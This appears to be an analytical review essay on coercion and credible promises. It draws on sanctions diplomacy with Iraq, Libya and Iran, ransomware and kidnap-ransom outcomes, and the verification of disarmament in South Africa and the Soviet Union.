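Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had helped to run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995 and told inspectors about them. Iraq responded by disclosing what it assumed he had revealed, and left boxes of documents for inspectors to find on his chicken farm. According to a 2004 CIA review, Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean. But the documents described work that the inspectors had not suspected, so the disclosure increased suspicion, as Saddam had feared. Foreign governments concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things.

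American officials then confirmed Saddam's other fear. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made his removal official American policy. Iraq had already stopped cooperating with inspectors that August, and in December it accepted four days of bombing rather than comply.

The recordings are good evidence that Iraqi leaders saw no way to end the sanctions, but weaker evidence that this belief alone explains their defiance. By mid-1995, France, Russia and China wanted the Security Council to relax the sanctions, so Saddam also had reason to think he could outlast them.

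### Libya: a promise that lasted eight years

Libya under Muammar Qaddafi faced sanctions over both its weapons programmes and the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1998 Washington and London separated the two issues. Libya could end the UN sanctions by handing over two suspects in the bombing, while the American sanctions would stay until it dealt with the weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999.

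After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Qaddafi took the danger of American force more seriously, yet he expanded his nuclear programme. His officials paid at least $100 million for equipment from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market. When secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003, Qaddafi suspected a trap. He told his foreign minister that the Americans and British would "laugh at us" and use any admission against him, as they had with Saddam.

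American and British officials addressed this fear by keeping the talks secret from Israel and hawks in Washington, including John Bolton, a senior State Department official. In October they intercepted a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but the negotiators told the Libyans privately. Qaddafi's son later said that their discretion reassured his father. Libya let experts visit its weapons sites within two weeks, and it admitted more after the negotiators produced a recording of one of its officials talking to Khan.

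On 13 December American soldiers captured Saddam, and Qaddafi hesitated again. A phone call from Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded him to go ahead. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its forbidden weapons.

President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the deal to the war in Iraq. Pauly argues instead that the invasion and Saddam's capture both made Qaddafi more cautious about conceding, and that he conceded only after he was reassured. The order of events supports this, but the threat of force was present throughout 2003. The case therefore suggests that Libya needed reassurance as well as pressure, but it cannot show what reassurance alone would have achieved. Much of the evidence also comes from negotiators and Qaddafi's son, who all had reasons to describe the talks as trust-building.

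The United States lifted most of its sanctions, and in 2006 Britain signed a letter with Libya in which each promised not to use force against the other. In 2011 Libyans rebelled, and American and British aircraft helped them overthrow Qaddafi. Accounts by President Obama and his advisers suggest that before intervening they were thinking about a possible massacre and barely discussed the 2003 bargain. The promise may have been sincere in 2003, but different leaders had to keep it, and they had other priorities.

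### Iran: a deal, a withdrawal and two wars

Iran's leaders knew what had happened to Qaddafi when they negotiated limits on their nuclear programme with the United States and five other powers. Sanctions had hurt Iran badly, and its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014. But Iranian negotiators worried that Washington would lift the nuclear sanctions and reimpose them on other grounds, such as terrorism or missiles.

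The Obama administration confined the talks to Iran's nuclear programme, and the final text barred reimposing the same sanctions under another label. The administration also discouraged Israel from attacking and negotiated a law under which opponents in Congress would in practice need a two-thirds majority to block the deal. Inspectors had already published much of what they knew about Iran's past weapons work, so Iran had less to fear from new revelations. The parties agreed to the deal in July 2015.

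The dilemma reappeared when Washington tried to stop the punishment. To scare companies away from Iran, American officials had encouraged the belief that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, were involved in almost every business there. The Guards remained under sanctions after the deal, and many banks and companies stayed away. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the sanctions at the State Department, later thought this tactic might not have been worth it.

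In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could revoke a nuclear deal with the stroke of a pen. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. His administration restored the sanctions and issued twelve demands, which covered missiles and regional policy as well as nuclear work.

Pauly compares the two rounds of sanctions on Iran. Iran's oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day when it made concessions between 2013 and 2015. Under the renewed sanctions, exports fell below half a million in 2020, yet Iran expanded its nuclear programme. This is good evidence that economic pain alone had not produced the 2015 deal. But Washington was also demanding far more the second time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its broken promise.

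In 2021, the Biden administration began talks to revive the nuclear deal with Iran, but they failed. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again, which an American official called "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The Trump administration had also spent its last weeks adding sanctions that a successor would find hard to lift.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States and Iran negotiated again, and Washington came to insist that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. On 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In late August, Britain, France and Germany started a process that a month later restored the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal. On 28 February 2026, days after another round of talks, the United States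 and Israel attacked again and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader.

A target can usually expect negotiating to at least postpone the harm. Iran's leaders now have reason to doubt even that. Before 2015, Washington had restrained Israel, a possible spoiler in Pauly's terms, but ten years later it fought alongside Israel. Still, distrust may not be what prevented a deal in 2025. Iran had refused for two decades to give up enrichment, and might have refused even a fully trustworthy coercer.

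### Distrust or an excessive demand?

A target may refuse to comply because it distrusts the coercer or because it finds the demand excessive. In principle these explanations are easy to separate, because a better guarantee should persuade only the distrustful target. The clearest evidence would therefore come from a case in which the guarantee improved while the demand stayed the same.

Libya in the autumn of 2003 comes close to a case where only the assurance changed, because the negotiators kept asking for the same disarmament while working to reassure Qaddafi. The change in 1998 is less clear, because Washington separated the Lockerbie and weapons issues at about the time it stopped seeking Qaddafi's overthrow. Libya therefore faced a smaller demand and also had more reason to believe the promise. Pauly accordingly attributes Libya's earlier defiance mainly to the size of the demand.

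Iraq shows why it can be hard to separate distrust of a coercer from resistance to an excessive demand. A ruler who suspects that the coercer secretly wants him gone will refuse to disarm, which looks like distrust. If the coercer then announces that aim, the same refusal looks like a response to an excessive demand. Pauly roughly follows this division, treating distrust as the main cause of Iraq's defiance until 1998 and the demand for Saddam's removal as an added obstacle afterwards. Yet Saddam's advisers had suspected for years that Washington would keep the sanctions for political reasons, and the announcement confirmed their suspicion.

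Adding demands after a concession creates both problems at once. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes how Japan offered concessions in August 1941 to end an American oil embargo, and President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. Japan offered more, and in late November Washington presented ten more demands. Each addition meant Japan had to concede more to get a deal, and also gave Tokyo reason to doubt that conceding would end the embargo.

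It is also hard to measure how far a target believed a promise. Pauly relies on leaders' own words where possible and also considers changes in the coercer's strategy. Using those changes as evidence risks circularity, because the theory is supposed to show that they altered the target's beliefs. Pauly rates Iran's belief in the American promise as high during the talks that led to the 2015 deal, but in April 2015 Khamenei said publicly that he had told his officials "to not trust the opposing side". He may have been speaking for a domestic audience, or he may have distrusted Washington and still thought the deal worth the risk.

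### Concessions without reassurance

Pauly acknowledges that two episodes from the months around the invasion of Iraq don't fit the theory. Saddam let the inspectors return in late 2002, although Washington had done almost nothing to reassure him. In 2003, after American troops had conquered Iraq in three weeks, Iran suspended uranium enrichment, accepted stricter inspections and secretly halted its organised effort to build a nuclear weapon. It did so even though the Bush administration had not promised restraint.

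A severe threat can make a target comply even when it expects to be betrayed. Suppose the target loses 10 by partially retreating and 300 if it is invaded. If the chance of invasion is 0.9 after defiance and 0.8 after retreat, its expected loss is 250 if it retreats and 270 if it defies. The target should retreat although it thinks the coercer will probably invade anyway, because an invasion would be so harmful that even a small reduction in its likelihood outweighs the loss from retreating.

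Iran could expect some reduction in the risk of attack without a promise from anyone. Washington had justified the war in Iraq by pointing to forbidden weapons, so halting the most visible nuclear work removed an argument for attacking Iran next. Saddam also gave up little when he readmitted inspectors in 2002, but that was because he had no forbidden weapons left for them to find.

Iran also limited what it gave up. Khamenei chose a middle course between abandoning the nuclear programme and racing to complete it, and some weapons research continued in forms that Iran could deny. A letter reportedly from the Iranian government offered wider talks and asked Washington not to support regime change, but Washington did not reply. By 2005 the war in Iraq was tying down American ground forces and an invasion of Iran looked less likely. Iran resumed its nuclear work that August.

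## What happens after ransoms are paid

Ransom cases come closer than crises between governments to showing how often coercers stop once they get what they asked for. Criminals who live on ransoms make much the same demand thousands of times, while crises between governments are too few and too different from each other to give a reliable rate.

Much of the recent evidence concerns ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a digital key. The attackers sell the key, and increasingly they also copy the files first and sell a promise to delete the copies instead of publishing them. A victim can test the key but cannot check that every copy of its data is gone.

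### Keys that victims can test

Gangs often offer to decrypt a few files as proof that they can decrypt the rest. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) quotes a negotiation in which a gang called Akira asked for $1 million and offered to decrypt two or three files. Such a sample shows that the gang has a working key, but not that it will hand the key over.

After paying, the victim runs the key and finds out within days whether its files open. Once the victim has a complete set of working keys, the gang cannot take them back and can no longer use the encryption as leverage.

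Meurs and colleagues studied what victims got for their money by combining police records with those of a company that helps organisations respond to attacks. They identified 481 organisations hit by ransomware between January 2019 and January 2023. About a quarter of them, 119, had paid.

| What happened after payment | Victims | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| The gang supplied no key | 3 | 2.5% |
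| The key was late, partial or at first unusable | 8 | 6.7% |
| The gang demanded more money | at least 9 | 7.6% |
| The gang demanded more money over data it had not deleted | 0 | 0% |

At least 99 of the 119 victims had no recorded trouble, and the number is higher if any victim appears in the table twice. The 7.6 percent chance of a further demand is far below the two-thirds chance at which paying became the worse choice in the earlier repeated-payment example. The true rates of trouble are probably somewhat higher, because victims don't always report what happened next.

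Most of the further demands came from gangs that had held something back. After one company paid €10,000, the gang claimed that this was the price per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. (The researchers altered the sums slightly to protect victims.) Paying would have been cheaper if it had worked, but by then the company had good reason to doubt that it would. Another victim paid €6,000, then paid the €4,500 more that the gang immediately demanded, and recovered all its files.

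In a third case, a gang supplied only one of three keys. The victim got the other two at no extra charge by stressing how badly withholding them would damage the gang's reputation. This argument works only if the victim can tell that something is missing.

Many victims never pay, so they never test a decryption key. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, interviewed 33 Australians, most of whom had faced demands of a few hundred dollars. The great majority refused to pay, which Voce and Morgan attribute to distrust. One victim negotiated a small discount and got an offer to decrypt a single file, but broke off contact because they were still not convinced they would get their data back. Victims had other reasons for refusing too. Some had backups, others decided that the threat was empty, and one wrote, "I don't negotiate with blackmailers." A person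 who receives an anonymous message knows much less about the sender than a company whose advisers have dealt with the same gang before. *Ransomware Negotiation (2025)*, a game-theoretic study, concludes that rational victims pay only if they expect a good chance of recovering their files, so attackers need some system that lets victims learn the attackers' reputation.

### Deletion that nobody can check

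A victim that pays a gang to delete stolen data cannot verify the deletion. It may not even know whether the gang took anything. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models this uncertainty as a game in which attackers try to raise the ransom by signalling that they have stolen data. If the theft was real, the gang can send a video of the files being deleted, but the video cannot show that no other copy exists.

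PowerSchool, an American company whose software holds student records, received such a video. The hacker had encrypted nothing, so the company could pay only for the data's deletion, which makes the case unusually clear. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), PowerSchool received a ransom demand on 28 December 2024 and paid in or around January. On 4 May 2025, the Toronto and Peel school boards, among others, received ransom demands by email for the same data. PowerSchool did not believe that anyone had broken in again. The Record, which described the video, reported that the company had earlier said it was confident the matter was closed.

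It is unclear who sent the May emails. The Ontario commissioner attributes them to the original attacker, while Education Week (2025) reported that the sender might or might not belong to the same group. If someone else had obtained a copy of the data, the schools would have faced the same threat even if the original hacker had kept his word.

In October 2025 an American court sentenced Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former student, to four years in prison for this attack and the earlier extortion of a telecommunications company. That company had asked whether paying would end the threat. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025) quotes Lane's reply: "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." He then warned that the company's executives and employees would "see the same fate" if it kept stalling.

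Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States, dealt with a larger and more professional gang, known as ALPHV or BlackCat. Hackers working with the gang entered the company's network on 12 February 2024, copied data, and encrypted its systems nine days later. Andrew Witty, chief executive of the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, took responsibility for paying the ransom, which was $22 million according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*. He told a Senate committee that his overriding priority in dealing with the demand had been to protect people's health information (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024), which suggests that deletion of the stolen data was a large part of what he hoped to buy.

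ALPHV supplied software to independent hackers, known as affiliates, who broke into networks and usually kept 80 percent of the ransom. This time ALPHV's operators apparently kept everything. They closed down, claiming that the FBI had raided them, which SecurityWeek judged to be a cover for cheating the affiliate. About a month later, a group called RansomHub claimed to hold four terabytes of Change's data and demanded another ransom. BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that the group published some patient records as proof, while UnitedHealth said it had seen no evidence of a new attack. The most likely explanation is that the unpaid affiliate still had the data and took it elsewhere, which would mean that ALPHV had sold a promise it could not keep without the affiliate's cooperation.

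In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took control of servers belonging to LockBit, another group that supplied software to affiliates. Some of the data on them belonged to victims who had paid, according to the agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. In May the agency went further, saying in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data once a ransom was paid". The agency wanted to destroy LockBit's credibility, so it had a motive to publicise broken promises, but it also had the servers.

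Investigators also found many cases where LockBit's decryption software had failed. Those victims already knew about the failure, but victims whose data LockBit had kept could only have found out from a leak, a new demand or a police raid.

These findings are compatible with the zero in the last row of the table because a gang can keep stolen data for years without using it. Meurs and colleagues counted the demands that victims reported, while the police looked at what was on the disks. A victim whose data stayed on LockBit's servers could therefore appear in a study of reported demands as a case in which the gang kept its word.

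The zero also rests on few cases. Suppose that 40 of the 119 had paid partly for deletion, and that gangs make a new demand over undeleted data in 7 percent of such cases. The chance that none of the 40 would face a new demand is 0.93 to the 40th power, or about 5 percent. A rate somewhat below 7 percent could easily have gone unseen, and any demand made after the files were closed would not appear in them.

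### The payments nobody hears about

Victims rarely admit to paying (Axios, *PowerSchool says it paid ransom in December cyberattack*, 2025). A victim that pays and hears nothing more has little reason to tell anyone, whereas a second demand sent to several school boards soon reaches the newspapers. Well-known cases therefore probably make betrayal look more common than it is. But a company that has paid twice has even more to be embarrassed about, so some betrayals must also go unreported. Even when Witty testified, two weeks after RansomHub's leak became news, he didn't mention the second demand.

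Police and company records reduce this problem but don't remove it. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch companies report about 40 percent of attacks. They warn that their sample favours large, well-resourced organisations and tends to miss victims who broke the law by paying a sanctioned gang. Only one of Voce and Morgan's 33 interviewees spoke openly about paying, so their study provides a lot of evidence about refusal but almost none about what happens after payment.

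Victims also choose whom to pay. If advisers know which gangs keep their promises and steer clients away from the rest, the 119 payers will have dealt with more reliable gangs than the average victim does. Their good results would then show that payment often works when an informed victim decides to pay, but would overstate how well it would work for a victim who paid any gang that asked.

There is a hint of such selection in 237 negotiation transcripts that the same researchers collected in July 2025. Victims paid in 53 of them, or 22 percent. Akira, Conti and REvil were each paid in about a third of their negotiations, but LockBit in only 3 of 45. Meurs and colleagues point to LockBit's reluctance to give discounts. Distrust could also have contributed, though the figures alone cannot show it.

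### Why most hostages come home

Kidnappers have long faced the same problem of trust. Once the family pays, the kidnapper has the money and still holds a hostage who could become a witness. Yet around 90 percent of hostages whose kidnappers demand a concession return alive, according to *Kidnap* (2020), a CIR Magazine review of a book by Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London. In the book, also titled *Kidnap*, Shortland puts the figure at 97.5 percent for insured victims.

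Shortland attributes the high rate to how insurers organise the trade. A family usually deals with kidnappers only once, but about 20 firms at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, dominate kidnap insurance and face such cases repeatedly. They share information about who released hostages and who cheated, so a kidnapper who kills a hostage may find that nobody will bargain with him next time, even though the next family has never dealt with him.

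They also manage each exchange closely. *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Shortland, Good Authority, 2016) describes how consultants first confirm that the caller holds a living hostage. They then bargain slowly and arrange the delivery of the money so that police, thieves or rival gangs don't intercept it. Most cases end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Slow bargaining is mainly meant to keep kidnapping from becoming too profitable, but it should also discourage a second demand. A family that pays a large sum at once suggests that it has more, which gives the kidnapper more reason to keep the hostage and ask again than if the family had visibly struggled to raise each instalment.

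Insurers also have to discipline their own side, because a negotiator who overpays frees one hostage quickly but leaves later victims worse off. Lloyd's can exclude a firm that ignores the common rules. Ransomware has no equally strong system. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a comparison of the two trades by a London security think tank, found that cyber insurers had not agreed on how best to negotiate, especially over stolen data, and that competition had kept them from building shared institutions. Victims cannot always trust their own negotiators either. In April 2026 Angelo Martino, who negotiated for ransomware victims, pleaded guilty in a case in which he had passed their confidential information to attackers to raise the ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026).

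Armed groups that control territory can also make releases more reliable. *A Protection Model of Kidnapping*, a study of Colombia, found that kidnapping was extremely rare in municipalities that a drug cartel or an insurgent group controlled outright, and more common where several groups competed to sell protection. Families paid unusually high ransoms to insurgents such as the FARC, who held people for a long time but were known for releasing them smoothly. Other criminals therefore sold prominent hostages to these insurgents. According to the study, the FARC appears so often in kidnapping statistics because it specialised in collecting ransoms, including for people it had not seized.

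The system works less well when kidnappers want something from a government. The law keeps insurers out of terrorist cases, and governments have neither a fixed budget nor a common policy. In the Good Authority article, Shortland notes that terrorists often torture or kill hostages from countries that refuse to negotiate, to pressure other governments. Harming one hostage can therefore make a terrorist group's next demand more effective.

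Insured hostages often work for companies or aid organisations that can pay, so we cannot attribute the whole difference between the 90 and 97.5 percent release rates to insurers. Coming home alive is also a broader outcome than release after a single payment. It can include people who escaped or were rescued by soldiers, and it would include a hostage released after the family paid twice.

### What a hostage-taker can offer and a data thief can't

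Both trades depend on future customers. A gang that plans to close has no future business to lose, like the threatener in the last round of Shavell and Spier's model. ALPHV's usual share of the $22 million would have been $4.4 million, so it gained another $17.6 million by keeping everything. Keeping to the usual split would have been more profitable only if ALPHV's reputation was worth more than that in later business. Concern for its reputation may therefore keep a gang honest over ordinary ransoms but not over an exceptionally large one.

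A coercer's reputation also matters only if future targets can recognise it. The FARC fought under one name for decades and could not easily change it. A ransomware gang can quickly drop its name, and the sender of the PowerSchool emails had no established name to lose. Some gangs do invest in a brand, and LockBit's was valuable enough for police to attack it directly. Average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent in the three months after police seized its servers. The police had disrupted its equipment as well as its reputation, so the fall doesn't show how much the reputation mattered.

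The person who makes the promise must also control everyone able to break it. LockBit had 194 affiliates. After one of them attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's leader apologised, supplied a free key and announced that the attacker had been expelled. The National Crime Agency found that this affiliate had stayed, built 127 attacks and entered 50 negotiations. The affiliate in the Change Healthcare case was a spoiler in Pauly's sense. A hostage is easier to control because she can be in only one place. Whoever holds her can release her, and captors who sell her to another group no longer have her.

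When a kidnap victim is released, her family can see that she is free. The kidnappers could seize her again, but they would have to find, overpower and hide her again, and she would probably be more careful. By contrast, the person who threatened the Ontario school boards only had to send an email.

A coercer that expects to make only one demand has no future deals to protect by keeping its word. The insurers' method doesn't help, because it works by punishing cheats in the next negotiation, and a stable identity helps little if there are no future targets to warn. Such a coercer may still have control over its subordinates, and if it acts alone it may have more control than any ransomware gang. Whether the target can see that the coercer has delivered depends on the promise. The target can see the return of a prisoner or a piece of land, but if the coercer promises to give up its means of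 doing harm, the target may be no better able to check than PowerSchool was.

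## Weapons that cannot be shown to be gone

A hidden bomb or a secret laboratory can remain usable after the target complies, and the target may have no way to confirm that the coercer has given it up. The owner of stolen data has the same problem, because they cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy.

A coercer with a hidden weapon has to convince the target that the weapon exists, or the threat will look like a bluff. It also has to keep the target from finding the weapon, since the target could then destroy it instead of conceding. Once the target has conceded, the coercer has to convince the target that the weapon is gone.

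A demonstration can prove that a weapon exists without revealing where the others are. South Africa, which secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, prepared for such a demonstration. According to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, engineers designed the country's first device so that they could quickly detonate it underground to show its nuclear capability.

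But a demonstration shows only that the coercer had at least one weapon. To disarm convincingly, it must show that it had no more than it handed over. Its earlier secrecy makes this harder, because the better it hid its weapons, the weaker the evidence from a search that finds no more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts that in 2002 the lack of direct evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes did not surprise American intelligence agencies, because they knew Iraq was skilled at concealment. A coercer could avoid the problem by listing every weapon and its location at the outset, but the target could then use the list to plan an attack.

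### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a coercer has surrendered one weapon and the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the coercer has a second. Inspectors search and find nothing. How much this should reassure the target depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a second weapon if there was one.

Suppose there are 200 such cases, half of them with a second weapon. If inspectors find a hidden weapon 60 percent of the time, they miss it in 40 of those 100 cases. They also find nothing in the 100 cases without one, so a hidden weapon remains in 40 of the 140 clean searches, or about 29 percent. If they find a hidden weapon only 5 percent of the time, they miss it in 95 cases, and a weapon remains in 95 of 195 clean searches. The target learns almost nothing from such a search, because the chance of a hidden weapon falls only from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

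Three searches that found nothing, each with an independent 60 percent chance of detecting a second weapon if there were one, would lower the probability that one exists to about 6 percent. It would take 18 of the poor searches to match one good one. But searches are rarely independent, because inspectors who return to the same buildings will miss whatever is elsewhere. If there is a 40 percent chance that a second weapon would be somewhere they are not allowed to enter, the probability that one exists cannot fall below 29 percent, however often they search the places open to them.

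Files, designs and other things that people can copy are even harder to rule out. Copies can be small and numerous, and inspectors who destroy one cannot tell whether it was the last.

A coercer may also destroy everything and then rebuild using what its experts know. In South Africa, one of the inspectors' criteria for counting a component as destroyed was that nobody could restore it "faster or more economically than it could be redesigned or rebuilt". This standard is sensible, but destruction that meets it protects the target only for as long as rebuilding takes. Suppose a clean inspection has lowered the chance of a second weapon to 29 percent, but a coercer without one has a 50 percent chance of building a replacement within a year. The coercer then has about a 64 percent chance of having a weapon in a year's time.

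Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero bombs needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. One extra bomb makes little difference to a country that already has a hundred, but a country that is supposed to have none could gain a great deal from one.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

When South Africa's government decided to stop making nuclear weapons in November 1989, it had six finished devices and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. By early September 1991, technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium, the scarce material at the core of each device, and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. An agreement allowing international inspections came into force ten days later.

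South Africa then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning that it had ever built a bomb. It had no obligation to disclose past weapons work, and Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

The inspectors' first report, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), shows how little a clean inspection can reveal. At a military site in the Kalahari Desert, they saw a corrugated-metal building with a large concrete ramp. Their hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing, and South Africa had never tested a device there, but the site contained two shafts prepared for such tests in the 1970s. The inspectors also found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of nuclear facilities was incomplete,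 though their calculations of how much uranium had passed through two plants showed some discrepancies.

De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of the weapons programme's documents the day before. South Africa then let inspectors visit every site they asked to see and interview the people who had run the programme. Between late 1991 and September 1993, the IAEA carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections. Its team traced the enriched uranium from the enrichment plant to the weapons factory and back. The team used thousands of the plant's operating records to check that it could not have made much more than South Africa had declared, and compared the serial numbers on surviving components with the logbooks. In July 1993, inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

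The inspectors could not directly confirm that South Africa had no other bomb, but they could check whether any enriched uranium was missing. Schelling (1980) recommends this kind of substitution in *The Strategy of Conflict* for promises whose fulfilment nobody can see. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot, for example, can agree to pay only if the candidate wins. Uranium was a good substitute in South Africa because every bomb needed it, it was hard to enrich, and the enriched material came from a single plant. The inspectors were also lucky that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since inspection agreements require countries to keep such records for only five years.

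Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the programme. The IAEA still found "no indication" of surviving sensitive components. This finding was worded much like the one a year earlier, but it was far stronger because the inspectors now knew what to look for and had help from the people who had built the bombs.

Even so, the IAEA planned to keep using South Africa's standing invitation to visit. Its statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. That broader conclusion required extra inspection powers, which South Africa had accepted in 2002.

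South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* records that only the dismantling of the nuclear programme was verified internationally.

### The Soviet programme that a treaty didn't stop

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the country's leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme only months earlier. Britain's draft of the treaty had provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

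The Soviet programme eventually spread across 40 to 50 facilities, many in nominally civilian organisations. It included factories meant to start production only when a major war seemed likely, so inspectors might have found a factory without finding any weapons in it. Russia poses a similar problem today. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and experts it could use for weapons.

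In October 1989 the head of one of the main Soviet biological weapons research facilities defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His military officials also habitually lied to him. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. The officers kept their posts.

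Russia agreed in September 1992 to let American and British experts visit its military biological sites, but talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996. Western governments had more success with the civilian sites, where they paid to convert laboratories to peaceful work and could see the results. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, and he said there was no way of knowing whether weapons work continued there. Opening dozens of other sites offers limited reassurance if any remaining weapons are most likely to be in those three. Russian officials later went back to denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

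The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but for a time American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. Soviet intelligence never found where the work was supposed to be happening because there was nothing to find, but it could also have failed to find a real programme that was well hidden. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception didn't influence the Soviet decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

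The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light because a scientist defected, and South Africa's nuclear programme because its president confessed. This suggests that outsiders are poor at finding hidden programmes, but two cases are too few to estimate how often they fail, and programmes that nobody discovered are missing from the record. South Africa had scarce material to count, but it also cooperated far more than Russia's military did, so the contrast between the two cases doesn't show that biological disarmament is impossible to verify.

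### Inspections reveal other secrets

A government may refuse inspections even if it has no forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections which could reassure the other side often also help it attack. In their model, a rival monitors a state that might arm. Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because a state that expects to lose the benefits of an agreement if caught will cheat only if its chance of success is high enough. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

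Suppose inspections need at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. If any inspection with a detection chance above 40 percent would reveal enough to make an attack tempting, no agreement is possible. If better procedures raise that limit to 80 percent, any detection chance from 60 to 80 percent would work.

Iraq had this problem in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors wanted to enter them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people on earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections of sites connected with his security. Senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding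 weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and safety, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about inspections is more plausible than the claim about war, because Washington had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998 and might have wanted him gone even if it had been sure he had no weapons.

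An inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, British officials opposed inspections of the country's armed forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, a shortage the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain did accept limits on large warships, since other countries could see these ships being built without sending inspectors.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in their 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but concluded that the United States couldn't accept them itself. They later proposed giving inspectors access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Both governments knew this would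 miss some violations.

This solution depended on missiles being large objects that had to leave a factory. Better technology won't necessarily help with weapons that lack these features. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve spying as well as monitoring, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the same concern to agreements about AI.

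### When neither side can see the claim clearly

Poor observation can lead to conflict even if each side knows exactly what the other wants. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant and a responder who both gain by avoiding a fight. The claimant takes a share of their joint gain, which is worth 1, but can also take more than 1, leaving the responder worse off than if they had fought. The responder sees only an imprecise signal of how much the claimant has taken, then accepts or fights.

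If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than 1, so the responder has to fight when the signal looks bad enough. Except in outcomes where the responder always fights, the claimant takes exactly 1. The responder is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, and sometimes fights. The risk of conflict depends on how precise the signal is. If the errors follow a bell curve, Wolitzky's formula implies at least a 4.5 percent chance of conflict when the standard deviation is 0.1, and at least 30 percent when it is 0.5.

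The claim in the model could represent weapons that a coercer quietly keeps after a settlement, though the model isn't specifically about disarmament. It wouldn't help the coercer to say that it has kept nothing. In the model, such statements don't reduce conflict, because a claimant that had taken a lot would say the same.

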